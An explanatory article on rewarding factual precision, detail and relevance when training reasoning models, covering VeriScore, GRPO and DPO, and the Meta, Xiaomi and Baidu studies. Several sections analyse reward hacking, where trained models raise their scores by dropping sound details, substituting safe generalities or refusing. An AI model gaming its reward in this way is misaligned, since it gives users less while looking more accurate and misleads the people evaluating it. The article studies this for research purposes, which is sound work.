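# Rewarding detail and relevance alongside factual precision when training reasoning models

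## How long answers are checked and how models are trained on the result

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. They are a particular problem in long answers because a page about a hospital or a treaty can contain forty separate statements, and few readers will check them all. One remedy is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model writes several answers, an automatic scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

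In 2025 several laboratories trained models with a reward for factual accuracy and found that a model can raise its accuracy by saying less, or by saying true things that nobody asked about. To keep models informative, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposed rewarding detail and relevance as well. This paper, hereafter the Meta study, came out of Meta's research laboratory and first appeared in August 2025. Whether such a reward works depends on how a machine counts the true statements in an essay, and on how training uses that count to change the model.

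### Why a long answer is hard to mark

Most of this work concerns reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes these as models trained through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, so that they can write a long internal chain of thought first. Developers trained the early ones largely on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check reliably. A program can compare a final number with the correct one, or run the code to test whether it works. A one-word reply to a trivia question is nearly as easy to check, since the program only has to match it against a stored answer.

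None of this works for a request like "Tell me about Bellevue Hospital", because there is no single right text to store and two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. An answer can also be nine-tenths right, which a pass-or-fail mark would not show. People can check long answers, but slowly. In *HalluHard*, a test of hallucination in long conversations (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and judge some 120 statements from ten answers. Another option is to ask a second language model whether the whole answer is accurate, but Chen and colleagues rejected this because even the best models hallucinate when they judge a long text unaided. The remaining option is to split the answer into small statements and check each one against outside evidence.

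### VeriScore, step by step

The Meta study does this with VeriScore, a system that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed for mixed prose, where facts sit beside advice and opinion. It remains in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) ran it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Suppose someone asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies:

Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1911. She kept a grey cat in her laboratory. She died in 1944.

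A language model first goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts claims, which are checkable statements of fact. The model gets each sentence with the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "she" with "Marie Curie" and each claim makes sense alone. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The answer yields five claims, none of them from the last sentence, which is an opinion.

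VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query and keeps the title, link and snippet (the line or two of text that Google displays) of up to ten results. A language model compares the claim with these results and labels it. Every part of the claim needs support, so a claim that names the right prize but the wrong year would fail.

| Claim | What the search results show | Label |
|---|---|---|
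| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Same place and year | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Same prize and year | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Same prize and year | Supported |
| Marie Curie kept a grey cat in her laboratory | Nothing either way | Unsupported |
| Marie Curie died in 1944 | She died in 1934 | Unsupported |

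The last step is to count the supported claims (F = 3) and all claims (T = 5). Factual precision is F/T, here 60%, and the detail level is F.

The cat and the date of death are both labelled "unsupported", although only the date is known to be wrong. Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims because contradictions were rare. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and nearly all the rest inconclusive. "Unsupported" therefore means that ten search snippets did not back the claim. A true but obscure statement can get this label, and so can a long claim that connects several ideas, because a snippet seldom states the connection. A "hallucination rate" based on VeriScore includes these claims too.

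The numbers also depend on how the extractor divides the text into claims. If it had split the first sentence into a birthplace and a birth year, the same answer would have scored F = 4 and T = 6, or 67%. Song and colleagues give a real example in which an older checker, SAFE, turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including the claim that Longwood House is a place. The label also doesn't depend on the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore credits any claim supported by evidence. A correct sentence about the population of Warsaw would therefore have raised both F and the precision.

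The counts F and T depend on language models to decide what counts as a claim and whether the evidence backs it; only the search in between is ordinary software. Three human annotators agreed completely on 82% of the 50 claims that all of them labelled, so the task is reasonably well defined. The best verifier that Song and colleagues built from an open model scored 0.84 against the human labels on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Relying on search snippets also limits accuracy. Fan and colleagues built a judge that reads the cited pages, and it agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether a source contains the stated content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads snippets. The sample was small, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A scorer of this quality is good enough to rank models, but using it as a reward requires more care because training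 reinforces whatever scores well, including mislabelled claims.

### What the check found in the reasoning models of 2025

Before training anything, Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore on two well-known reasoning models and on a non-reasoning model from the same developer in each case. They used six sets of questions that call for long answers, among them requests for biographies and hard questions from real chatbot users. The averages were:

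| Model | Reasoning model? | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 |

The reasoning model had lower precision than its counterpart on all six sets. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims than its counterpart, but also many more unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it preferred QwQ-32B's on 68% of questions and DeepSeek-R1's on 55%. A grader (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) can evidently prefer an answer even when more of its claims fail the check, which is a good reason not to use a grader's preference as a substitute for precision in a reward.

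Chen and colleagues suspect that thinking first makes matters worse because training on mathematics and code neglected factuality. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found the same pattern with these two pairs of models and four smaller pairs, on three benchmarks that do not need long answers. They also read 200 cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. They blame rewards based only on the final answer. That fits the evidence, but the paired models differ in their training as a whole, so neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking. A cleaner test switches thinking on and off in the same model. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) did so with Qwen3 models on short trivia questions, and found that thinking corrected some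 answers and made others wrong.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both date from early 2025, and newer models do not all share their weakness. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of the same period, certainly did. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, o3 had an error rate of 24.2% on biographies, while the two models without a chain of thought, GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, stayed below 7%. But gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025 after training that specifically targeted hallucination, came in at 3.7%. (These percentages cannot be set beside VeriScore's. The grader was o3 with a web browser, and it listed only claims relevant to the question.)

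The more demanding measurement comes from Fan and colleagues in February 2026. Their questions cover law, medicine, research papers and programming. Outside programming, a claim fails if its cited source does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. Thinking lowered the hallucination rate of GPT-5 from 71.8% to 64.8%, and that of GPT-5.2 from 58.8% to 53.8%. It made no real difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 (75.8% without, 76.8% with). Longer thinking did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no thinking to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

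Error rates have kept falling since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen to be difficult, though this compares successive products and doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The finding behind the Meta study is therefore best read as a fact about models whose training had focused on mathematics and code, and it does not show that thinking before answering causes factual errors.

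### From a score to a changed model

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base model, meaning the model before factuality training. It is a small open model that does not produce a long chain of thought by default. To teach it the format, they had it write ten answers, each with a chain of thought, to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it to imitate the answer with the highest precision for each question. They then tried two ways of using VeriScore.

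One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which is offline, meaning that all the training data exists before training starts. The model wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 further questions, and the researchers scored them with VeriScore and kept the pair with the largest gap in precision. They discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than about 10%, since otherwise the model would have learned to prefer shorter answers. DPO then makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The drawback, as Amatya and colleagues explain, is that the model changes during training while the pairs stay fixed, so the pairs may resemble its current answers less and less.

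The other was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which is online. At each step the current model writes a fresh group of answers to a question, four in the Meta study, and each answer receives a reward R. The answer's advantage A is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

If precision is the only reward and the four answers score 0.60, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70, the mean is 0.65 and the advantages are −0.05, +0.15, −0.15 and +0.05. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The slightly changed model then writes four answers to the next question. Even a poor answer is reinforced if it scores above its group's mean. If shorter answers tend to score higher within their groups, the model learns to write short answers.

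The training update applies to everything the model wrote, including the chain of thought, although VeriScore checks only the final answer. Training therefore makes a line of reasoning more likely when it leads to an answer that scores well, whether or not the reasoning itself is accurate.

The usual form of GRPO, which Li and Ng set out, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The Meta study follows a variant that leaves this out. If the four rewards above were ten times closer together, dividing would give the same advantages as before, while subtraction alone would give advantages a tenth of the size. Subtraction alone looks safer with a scorer as noisy as VeriScore, because one wrong label in an answer with forty claims moves precision by 2.5 points, and a small difference between rewards may come only from such an error.

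### Making the check fast enough

VeriScore was slow, which delays online training because each update has to wait for scores. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, found that checking a typical answer of 14 sentences took 14 calls to the extracting model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifying model, about 100 seconds in all. Chen and colleagues put the figure at 2 minutes. Four answers to each of 4,000 questions make 16,000 checks, which would take 22 days at 2 minutes each if run one after another. DPO needed more checks, about 40,000, but they can be finished before training begins and spread across as many machines as are available. GRPO generates its answers during training, so they can't be scored in advance.

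The original program ran most of its steps one after another, though few of them had to be run that way. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences of an answer to the extractor at once, ran the searches in parallel, and sent all the claims to the verifier in one batch. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, running across 32 high-end graphics processors, handled both extraction and verification. The average time per answer fell to under 5 seconds, and the 22 days fell to less than one.

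VeriFastScore is a different system, despite its name. Rajendhran and colleagues trained one small model to read the whole answer together with search results for each sentence, and to write out all claims and labels in a single pass. It runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. The Meta version keeps the separate steps and is faster mainly because it runs them in parallel, which requires a great deal of hardware. For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used the original, slow VeriScore with its own extractor and verifier, so that the models used to compute the reward were not also used to evaluate the result.

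## Why a reward for precision alone favours saying less

A reward based only on factual precision, F/T, ignores how much an answer contains, though it is the obvious choice because VeriScore already produces F and T. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 1, the same as an answer with fifty claims that are all correct. As Chen and colleagues point out, the single claim is far easier to produce. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a one-claim answer has a 95% chance of containing no errors, while a fifty-claim answer has about an 8% chance.

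That comparison slightly misdescribes the incentive. Training raises the average reward, and this model's average precision is 95% at either length, so a precision reward would not favour short answers if all claims were equally reliable. It favours them because some claims are safer than others. A model writing about Marie Curie is more likely to be right about her Nobel Prizes than about the month she arrived in Paris, so it can raise its average precision by mentioning the prizes and leaving out the move.

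### When one more claim pays

Take an answer with F supported claims out of T, and suppose the model could add one more, which has probability p of passing the check. The expected precision becomes (F + p)/(T + 1), so the addition raises the expected reward only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{F}{T}.$$

Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of passing the check, p, is higher than the fraction of existing claims that are supported, F/T. With F = 30 and T = 40, the threshold is 0.75, so a claim with a 70% chance of passing would lower the expected score even though it is more than twice as likely to pass as to fail. The threshold rises as the answer becomes more precise, and with 38 of 40 claims supported, any new claim with less than a 95% chance of passing lowers the expected score. For an obscure claim, p can be well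 below the chance that the claim is true.

The Meta study uses a slightly different formula, F/(T+1), which Chen and colleagues call smoothed precision. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The same steps give a slightly lower threshold:

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

For 30 supported claims out of 40, the smoothed score is 30/41, or about 0.73. Adding 1 to the denominator also makes the score grow with length when every claim is true. An answer with T true claims and no false ones scores T/(T+1), so 1 claim scores 0.5, 9 claims score 0.9 and 49 claims score 0.98. A single true claim, which would get a perfect score under plain precision, now scores the same as 20 supported claims out of 39. This incentive to write longer answers fades quickly. Going from 1 true claim to 9 adds 0.4 to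 the score, while the next 40 add only 0.08.

To see how the two formulas differ, suppose a model can make six claims, with chances of 99%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of passing the check, and includes those most likely to pass first.

| Claims included | Expected supported claims | Expected F/T | Expected F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.970 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.947 | 0.710 |
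| 4 | 3.64 | 0.910 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 0.868 | 0.723 |
| 6 | 4.94 | 0.823 | 0.706 |

Plain precision is highest with a single claim. Smoothed precision is highest with four, which still leaves out two claims that would probably have been supported. Including them would add, on average, 1.3 supported claims and 0.7 unsupported ones. That trade-off might suit someone collecting leads for an essay, but it would not suit someone looking up a drug dose. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user state in the prompt what share of the facts should be correct, whereas with a fixed reward the trade-off is set during training and is the same for every user.

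In practice a model trained on precision is unlikely to end up writing one-sentence answers. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces now and then, and the training objective usually contains a brake as well. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses a version of the Meta reward as a baseline, writes the objective as

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

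where r is the reward and the second term measures how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one training started from. A larger β makes moving away more expensive. This slows any drift towards short answers, but it slows wanted changes too.

### Three ways to raise precision

A model can raise its precision by dropping guesses, by dropping sound details that carry some risk, or by replacing details with safe generalities. Researchers want it to drop guesses. Chen and colleagues print an example, a pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Before factuality training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named a founder and a year for the psychiatric ward, gave the emergency department over 170,000 visits a year, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model still mentioned the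 psychiatric care and the busy emergency department, but left out the ward's founder, its date and the number of visits. (The reward in that run covered relevance as well as precision.)

Dropping sound details makes an answer more reliable, but the reader learns less from it. Such details include the claims with a 70% and a 60% chance in the example above, and true facts that ten search snippets don't confirm.

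A model can replace specific facts with generalities and so say less without shortening its answer. "The hospital opened in 1736" becomes "the hospital has a long history", which is almost impossible to get wrong. Even the trained model's Bellevue answer includes some generalities, such as remarks about the hospital adapting to the city's needs and offering a range of services. When the extractor counts such a sentence as a claim, the claim is very likely to pass.

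Some invented numbers show how little the reward distinguishes between these changes:

| Change to the answer | F | T | F/T | F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Drop five guesses, one of them right | 29 | 35 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Drop ten specific details, seven of them right | 23 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Replace those ten details with ten safe generalities | 33 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

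Every change raises the reward under both formulas. Replacing details with generalities raises it about as much as removing guesses does. It also raises F, so even counting supported claims would show an improvement.

Answer length is not a reliable sign of lost detail either. Chen and colleagues note that more factual answers tend to be shorter simply because they leave out false statements. They measure detail by counting supported claims rather than words, because adding falsehoods can also make an answer longer.

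### What happened when Baidu rewarded truth without coverage

Experiments at the Chinese search company Baidu come close to a direct test. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that combines truthfulness with a checklist of facts the answer should cover. For comparison, they also trained models with GRPO on rewards that left out coverage.

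One of these runs started from a version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Its reward was FActScore, a forerunner of VeriScore that computes the share of claims supported by Wikipedia. Another run started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, before any training as an assistant. Its factual reward was the average score that a truthfulness model gave the answer's claims. Baidu had trained this model to judge claims without searching, and it was about 83% accurate on a balanced test. The arithmetic above applies to any such average, since a new claim raises the average only if its own score is higher.

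Li and colleagues report precision and "recall", which they define as the number of supported claims divided by a fixed number K, capped at 1. K is 32 for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and 64 for the LongFact and Factory question sets. Their recall therefore measures the detail level up to a cap, not whether an answer includes the most important facts. The win rates come from GPT-4.1, which compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

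| Model | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | .532 | .503 | .403 | – | – |
| After FActScore reward | .647 | .472 | .406 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| Raw pretrained model | .435 | .661 | .614 | – | – |
| After truthfulness reward alone | .724 | .369 | .633 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

The drop in content was clearest for the pretrained model on LongWiki, where the average number of supported claims, counting at most 32 per answer, fell from about 21 to about 12. The distilled model lost only about one claim per answer and gained 11.5 points in precision, a trade many readers would accept.

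Despite its name, that run combined the truthfulness reward with three auxiliary rewards from the full method: a small bonus from a model that predicts which answers people prefer, a penalty for badly formatted output, and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens (roughly 600 words). The missing coverage score explains the lost detail better than the length penalty does. Li and colleagues applied the same length penalty when they included the checklist, and LongWiki recall then rose to .681. When they set the weight on coverage to zero and kept a smaller score for getting checklist facts right, recall dropped to .434. The truthfulness run also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so little limited how far training could change it. Li and colleagues do not specify which auxiliary rewards they kept in the FActScore runs, which makes those runs harder to interpret.

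They call the outcome of FActScore-based training a "less-is-better" strategy that consistently sacrifices recall, but their tables show this loss only on LongWiki. On LongFact and Factory, recall stayed level or rose slightly, even with the truthfulness reward alone. When they applied the FActScore reward to the raw pretrained model, LongFact recall rose a little and GPT-4.1 preferred the new answers on 54.7% of questions. The condition p > F/T allows for this, because a precision reward favours adding any claim that is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. A pretrained model imitating a few example answers has probably left out many such claims. The detail level also rose in the Meta study's run with precision as the only reward.

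The low win rates are harder to explain by lost detail. After the FActScore reward, the distilled model gave as many supported claims on LongFact as before, with slightly higher precision, and still lost about 70% of the comparisons. More general claims would produce this pattern, but so would a duller style or worse organisation, because the prompt asked GPT-4.1 only which answer most people would prefer. Li and colleagues did not investigate which of these was the cause.

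### Earlier factuality training and the length of answers

Researchers had met the problem before 2025, when factuality training was mostly offline. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO on pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher average truthfulness. They scored truthfulness either with FActScore or with the model's confidence, which they measured by turning each claim into a question, asking the model that question 20 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer.

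On biographies, training on FActScore pairs raised the number of correct facts per answer from 12.2 to 17.1 for a Llama-2 model and from 13.8 to 14.8 for a Llama-1 model. Training on confidence pairs lowered it to 11.3 for Llama-2 and 10.6 for Llama-1. Errors fell sharply in all four cases. Both scores are averages over claims, so averaging alone does not determine whether a model will say less. That also depends on which claims score highly and what the model left out before training.

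Tian and colleagues also found that the training made sentences simpler and less conversational, and that one biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Neither F nor T measures this kind of damage.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger Llama-2 model, also with DPO. When they used only factuality pairs, correct facts per biography fell from 21.1 to 19.8 and the biographies became about 4% shorter. On two sets of more general questions, the answers grew by more than 20%. Yet the number of correct facts in one of those sets, FAVA, fell from 21.2 to 20.0, which shows that answers can get longer without becoming more detailed. Their full method added pairs chosen for how well the answer followed the instruction. Factuality training should make a model say less only where it knows less, as this model did when it wrote a relatively short reply about Marianne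 McAndrew, a little-known actress, and a detailed one about the Korean star Ji Sung.

Chen and colleagues read this history as showing that training for precision tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. "Tends to" is about as strong as the evidence allows. Their own first training stage, which selected answers for precision with no control for length, fits the pattern. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% while supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. (This stage also taught the model to write a chain of thought, so the selection may not be the only cause.)

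The next stage, DPO, therefore used only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 10% of each other and whose precision differed by more than 10 points, which left about 3,700 pairs. Matching lengths kept the answers from shrinking, and the trained model gave 25.7 supported claims per answer, more than the original Llama model. But the answers were still less useful, and GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's on only 37.8% of questions.

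The filter doesn't work with GRPO, which has no ready-made pairs to discard, so the reward has to be the main protection against thin or evasive answers.

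## How detail is scored: counting claims and grading richness

Besides length and the detail level, F, recall and richness ratings measure how much an answer contains. Recall is the share of a list of expected facts that the answer covers. For a richness rating, a grader judges how rich the answer seems without counting anything. The same text can score high on one measure and low on another.

The short answer about Marie Curie has three supported claims. Suppose we have a list of five expected facts: her birth in Warsaw in 1867, her two Nobel Prizes, and her discoveries of polonium and radium.

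| Change to the answer | Length | F | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 3/5 |
| Delete the cat and the date of death | Shorter | 3 | 3/5 |
| Add the names of her three sisters | Longer | 6 | 3/5 |
| Add the discoveries of polonium and radium | Longer | 5 | 5/5 |

Including the sisters gives the highest F, while including the two elements gives the highest recall, and most readers would rather know about the elements. Recall is the better measure wherever a good list exists, but for most questions nobody has written one. VeriScore's recall, like Baidu's, instead divides F by a constant K. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models make on a given set of questions. Chen and colleagues rejected this recall because K is a rather arbitrary target and the result can exceed 1, so they report F itself. K is also unstable, because it depends on which models contribute to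 the median. Amatya and colleagues found that changing those models moved F1@K, which combines precision with this recall, by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

The Meta study's detail score is log(1+F), where F is the number of supported claims. The other main attempt of 2025 was *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi (hereafter the Xiaomi study). Its detail score is a grader's rating, which creates quite different incentives from a count of claims.

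### The logarithm and its weight

The full Meta reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R_{\mathrm{rel}},$$

where the last part is the relevance score with its own weight μ. The weight λ sets how much the detail level matters beside precision, and Chen and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1.

With natural logarithms, doubling F from 30 to 60 adds about 0.68 to log(1+F), and doubling it again adds about the same. At λ = 0.1, each doubling adds roughly 0.07 to the reward, as much as a gain of seven percentage points in precision. At λ = 0.01, it adds less than one percentage point of precision would.

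The same arithmetic gives a new threshold for adding a claim. A claim that passes the check raises the logarithm from log(1+F) to log(2+F), while a claim that fails leaves it alone. If relevance stays the same, one more claim with probability p of passing raises the expected reward when

$$p > \frac{F/(T+1)}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\,\ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}}.$$

For the answer with F = 30 and T = 40, the threshold falls from about 0.73 at λ = 0 to 0.72 at λ = 0.01 and 0.65 at λ = 0.1. These figures are illustrative and are not results from the Meta study. They use natural logarithms, but the study's formula gives no base, and base 10 would give 0.69 at λ = 0.1.

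With the larger weight, the model gains by including a claim that has a 70% chance of passing, which it would leave out if only precision were rewarded. A weight of 1 would lower the threshold for including a claim to a 31% chance of passing, so the model would also gain by including claims that will probably fail.

Why use a logarithm at all, when λ could simply multiply F? The difference shows up in long answers:

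| Answer | No detail score | Logarithm, λ = 0.01 | Logarithm, λ = 0.1 | Plain count, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 30, T = 40 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| F = 300, T = 400 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

In an answer with 400 claims, one more barely changes the precision, so with a fixed bonus per supported claim, even a claim with a 16% chance of passing would be worth adding. A logarithmic bonus shrinks at about the same rate as a claim's effect on precision, so the chance of passing that makes a claim worth adding hardly changes as the answer grows.

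The logarithm slows the growth of the reward but never stops it, and F is an imperfect count. Amatya and colleagues note that VeriScore credits a supported claim even when the answer has already made it. When they scored the same answers twice, the extractor returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. At the smaller weight, λ = 0.01, a thirty-first supported claim adds 0.0003 through the logarithm, while one wrong label in a forty-claim answer moves smoothed precision by 0.024. Scoring noise therefore outweighs the reward for an extra claim in any single comparison, and the effect of that reward can only show over thousands of comparisons.

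Chen and colleagues set λ = 0 for their main model, and Amatya and colleagues point out that the released configuration does the same. The only direct reward for detail in that model comes from F/(T+1), which slightly favors longer answers.

### A grader's rating of richness

The Xiaomi study trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's own MiMo-7B. Some of its questions came with a document to answer from. For the others, the grader had a set of search results that the model never saw. The reward for a long answer is

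$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}.$$

The first part is 1 if the reference material supports every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty is 1 for faults such as garbled or repetitive text. The information-density penalty has three steps: 1 for an answer that gives only what the question needs, 0.5 for one with some further relevant information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. A well-formatted answer can therefore receive one of six rewards:

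| Grader's rating | Every claim supported | At least one claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and comprehensive | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Some further relevant information | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Only what the question needs | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Richness adds at most 0.2 to the reward, while a single unsupported claim can lower it by as much as 1. Suppose a bare answer is fully supported and earns 0.8. Adding enough detail to get the top rating raises the reward to 1 if every addition passes, but drops it to 0 if any fails. The additions therefore raise the expected reward only if the chance that all of them pass is above 80%. If the top rating takes ten more claims with independent errors, each claim needs about a 98% chance of passing, far higher than the Meta reward requires.

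The incentive changes once an answer contains an error. The answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has already lost the whole point, so adding an eleventh unsupported claim or correcting nine of the ten errors would not change its all-or-nothing score. Wang and colleagues also tried using the proportion F/T instead, which gave slightly more accurate claims but did little to increase the share of answers that were entirely correct.

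The training also encouraged caution in other ways. It included short questions on which "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, and a quarter of its maths problems had no solution. Wang and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Accuracy rose and the answers shrank

Wang and colleagues report two versions of the trained models. In one, the grader checked only the final answer. In the other, the model also wrote a summary of its reasoning for the grader to check. Checking the entire chain of thought used a lot of resources and made results on LongFact worse, perhaps because the grader treated tentative steps as final claims. To evaluate the trained models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, checked the answers to 100 LongFact questions and 100 biography requests from the FActScore set.

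Multiplying the number of claims by their accuracy gives the number of correct claims per answer:

| Model | LongFact claims | Accuracy | Correct claims | Biography claims | Accuracy | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Answer checked | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Answer and summary checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
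| MiMo-7B before training | 23.3 | 84.7% | 19.7 | 19.7 | 19.1% | 3.8 |
| Answer checked | 15.9 | 90.5% | 14.4 | 9.6 | 32.7% | 3.1 |
| Answer and summary checked | 15.9 | 91.2% | 14.5 | 11.3 | 27.2% | 3.1 |

Despite the density penalty, the number of claims fell in every case. On LongFact, this was a poor trade-off for readers who wanted information, since even the better version of Qwen3-4B lost six correct claims per answer to remove about two incorrect ones. Most of its claims had been right to begin with, but an all-or-nothing score penalizes even a few errors heavily.

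The results look much better on the biographies because the untrained model was wrong more often than right on them. The same version of Qwen3-4B made almost ten fewer incorrect claims per answer than the untrained model and about one more correct claim. No other version of either model gained correct claims. With 100 questions and no reported margins of error, the extra correct claim could be due to chance, but the drop in incorrect claims is too large for that.

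Refusals account for part of the fall. Human readers found that the trained Qwen3-4B models declined about 30% of the biography requests. A refusal contains no claims, so if 30% of the answers were refusals, an average of 8.0 claims per answer means about 11.4 per biography written. Wang and colleagues also count a refusal as correct. This inflates the share of entirely correct biographies, which rose from 5% to 44%, but does not affect the accuracy of individual claims.

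### Two alternatives to the rating

Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to prevent them. In one, a grader compared the new answer with one from the model before training, and the new answer earned an extra point if the grader judged it more informative, without considering accuracy. This did not meaningfully raise the number of claims.

They suggest that the original model's long answers contained so many hallucinations that the grader kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the bonus would have had little effect, because under GRPO a point that every answer receives cancels out. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also assumes that accuracy affected the grader's choices, although the grader was supposed to ignore it. The explanation fits the biographies better than LongFact, where about 90% of Qwen3-4B's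 original claims were correct.

The other alternative divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the original model's answer, with a maximum score of 1. Answers grew longer, mostly late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three sets of long questions. The ratio counted every claim, supported or not, so once an answer contained one error and had lost its point for accuracy, further false claims could only raise its score. The Meta score avoids this fault by counting only supported claims.

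### A claim count and a fact checklist at Baidu

Adding a claim count to the reward worked considerably better for Li and colleagues at Baidu. They had found that rewarding FActScore alone made their distilled model more precise, but GPT-4.1 preferred its answers much less often. They then trained the same starting model on FActScore combined with the number of claims, and separately with their full method, which includes a checklist of facts.

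| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (distilled model) | .532 | .503 | .403 | – | – |
| FActScore | .647 | .472 | .406 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| FActScore and claim count | .568 | .616 | .652 | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| Full method with checklist | .597 | .663 | .668 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

Recall here is the number of supported claims, up to a cap. On LongFact, rewarding this count raised recall from the equivalent of about 26 supported claims per answer to about 42. On LongWiki, it erased most of the precision gain from the FActScore reward, though the model was still more precise than before training.

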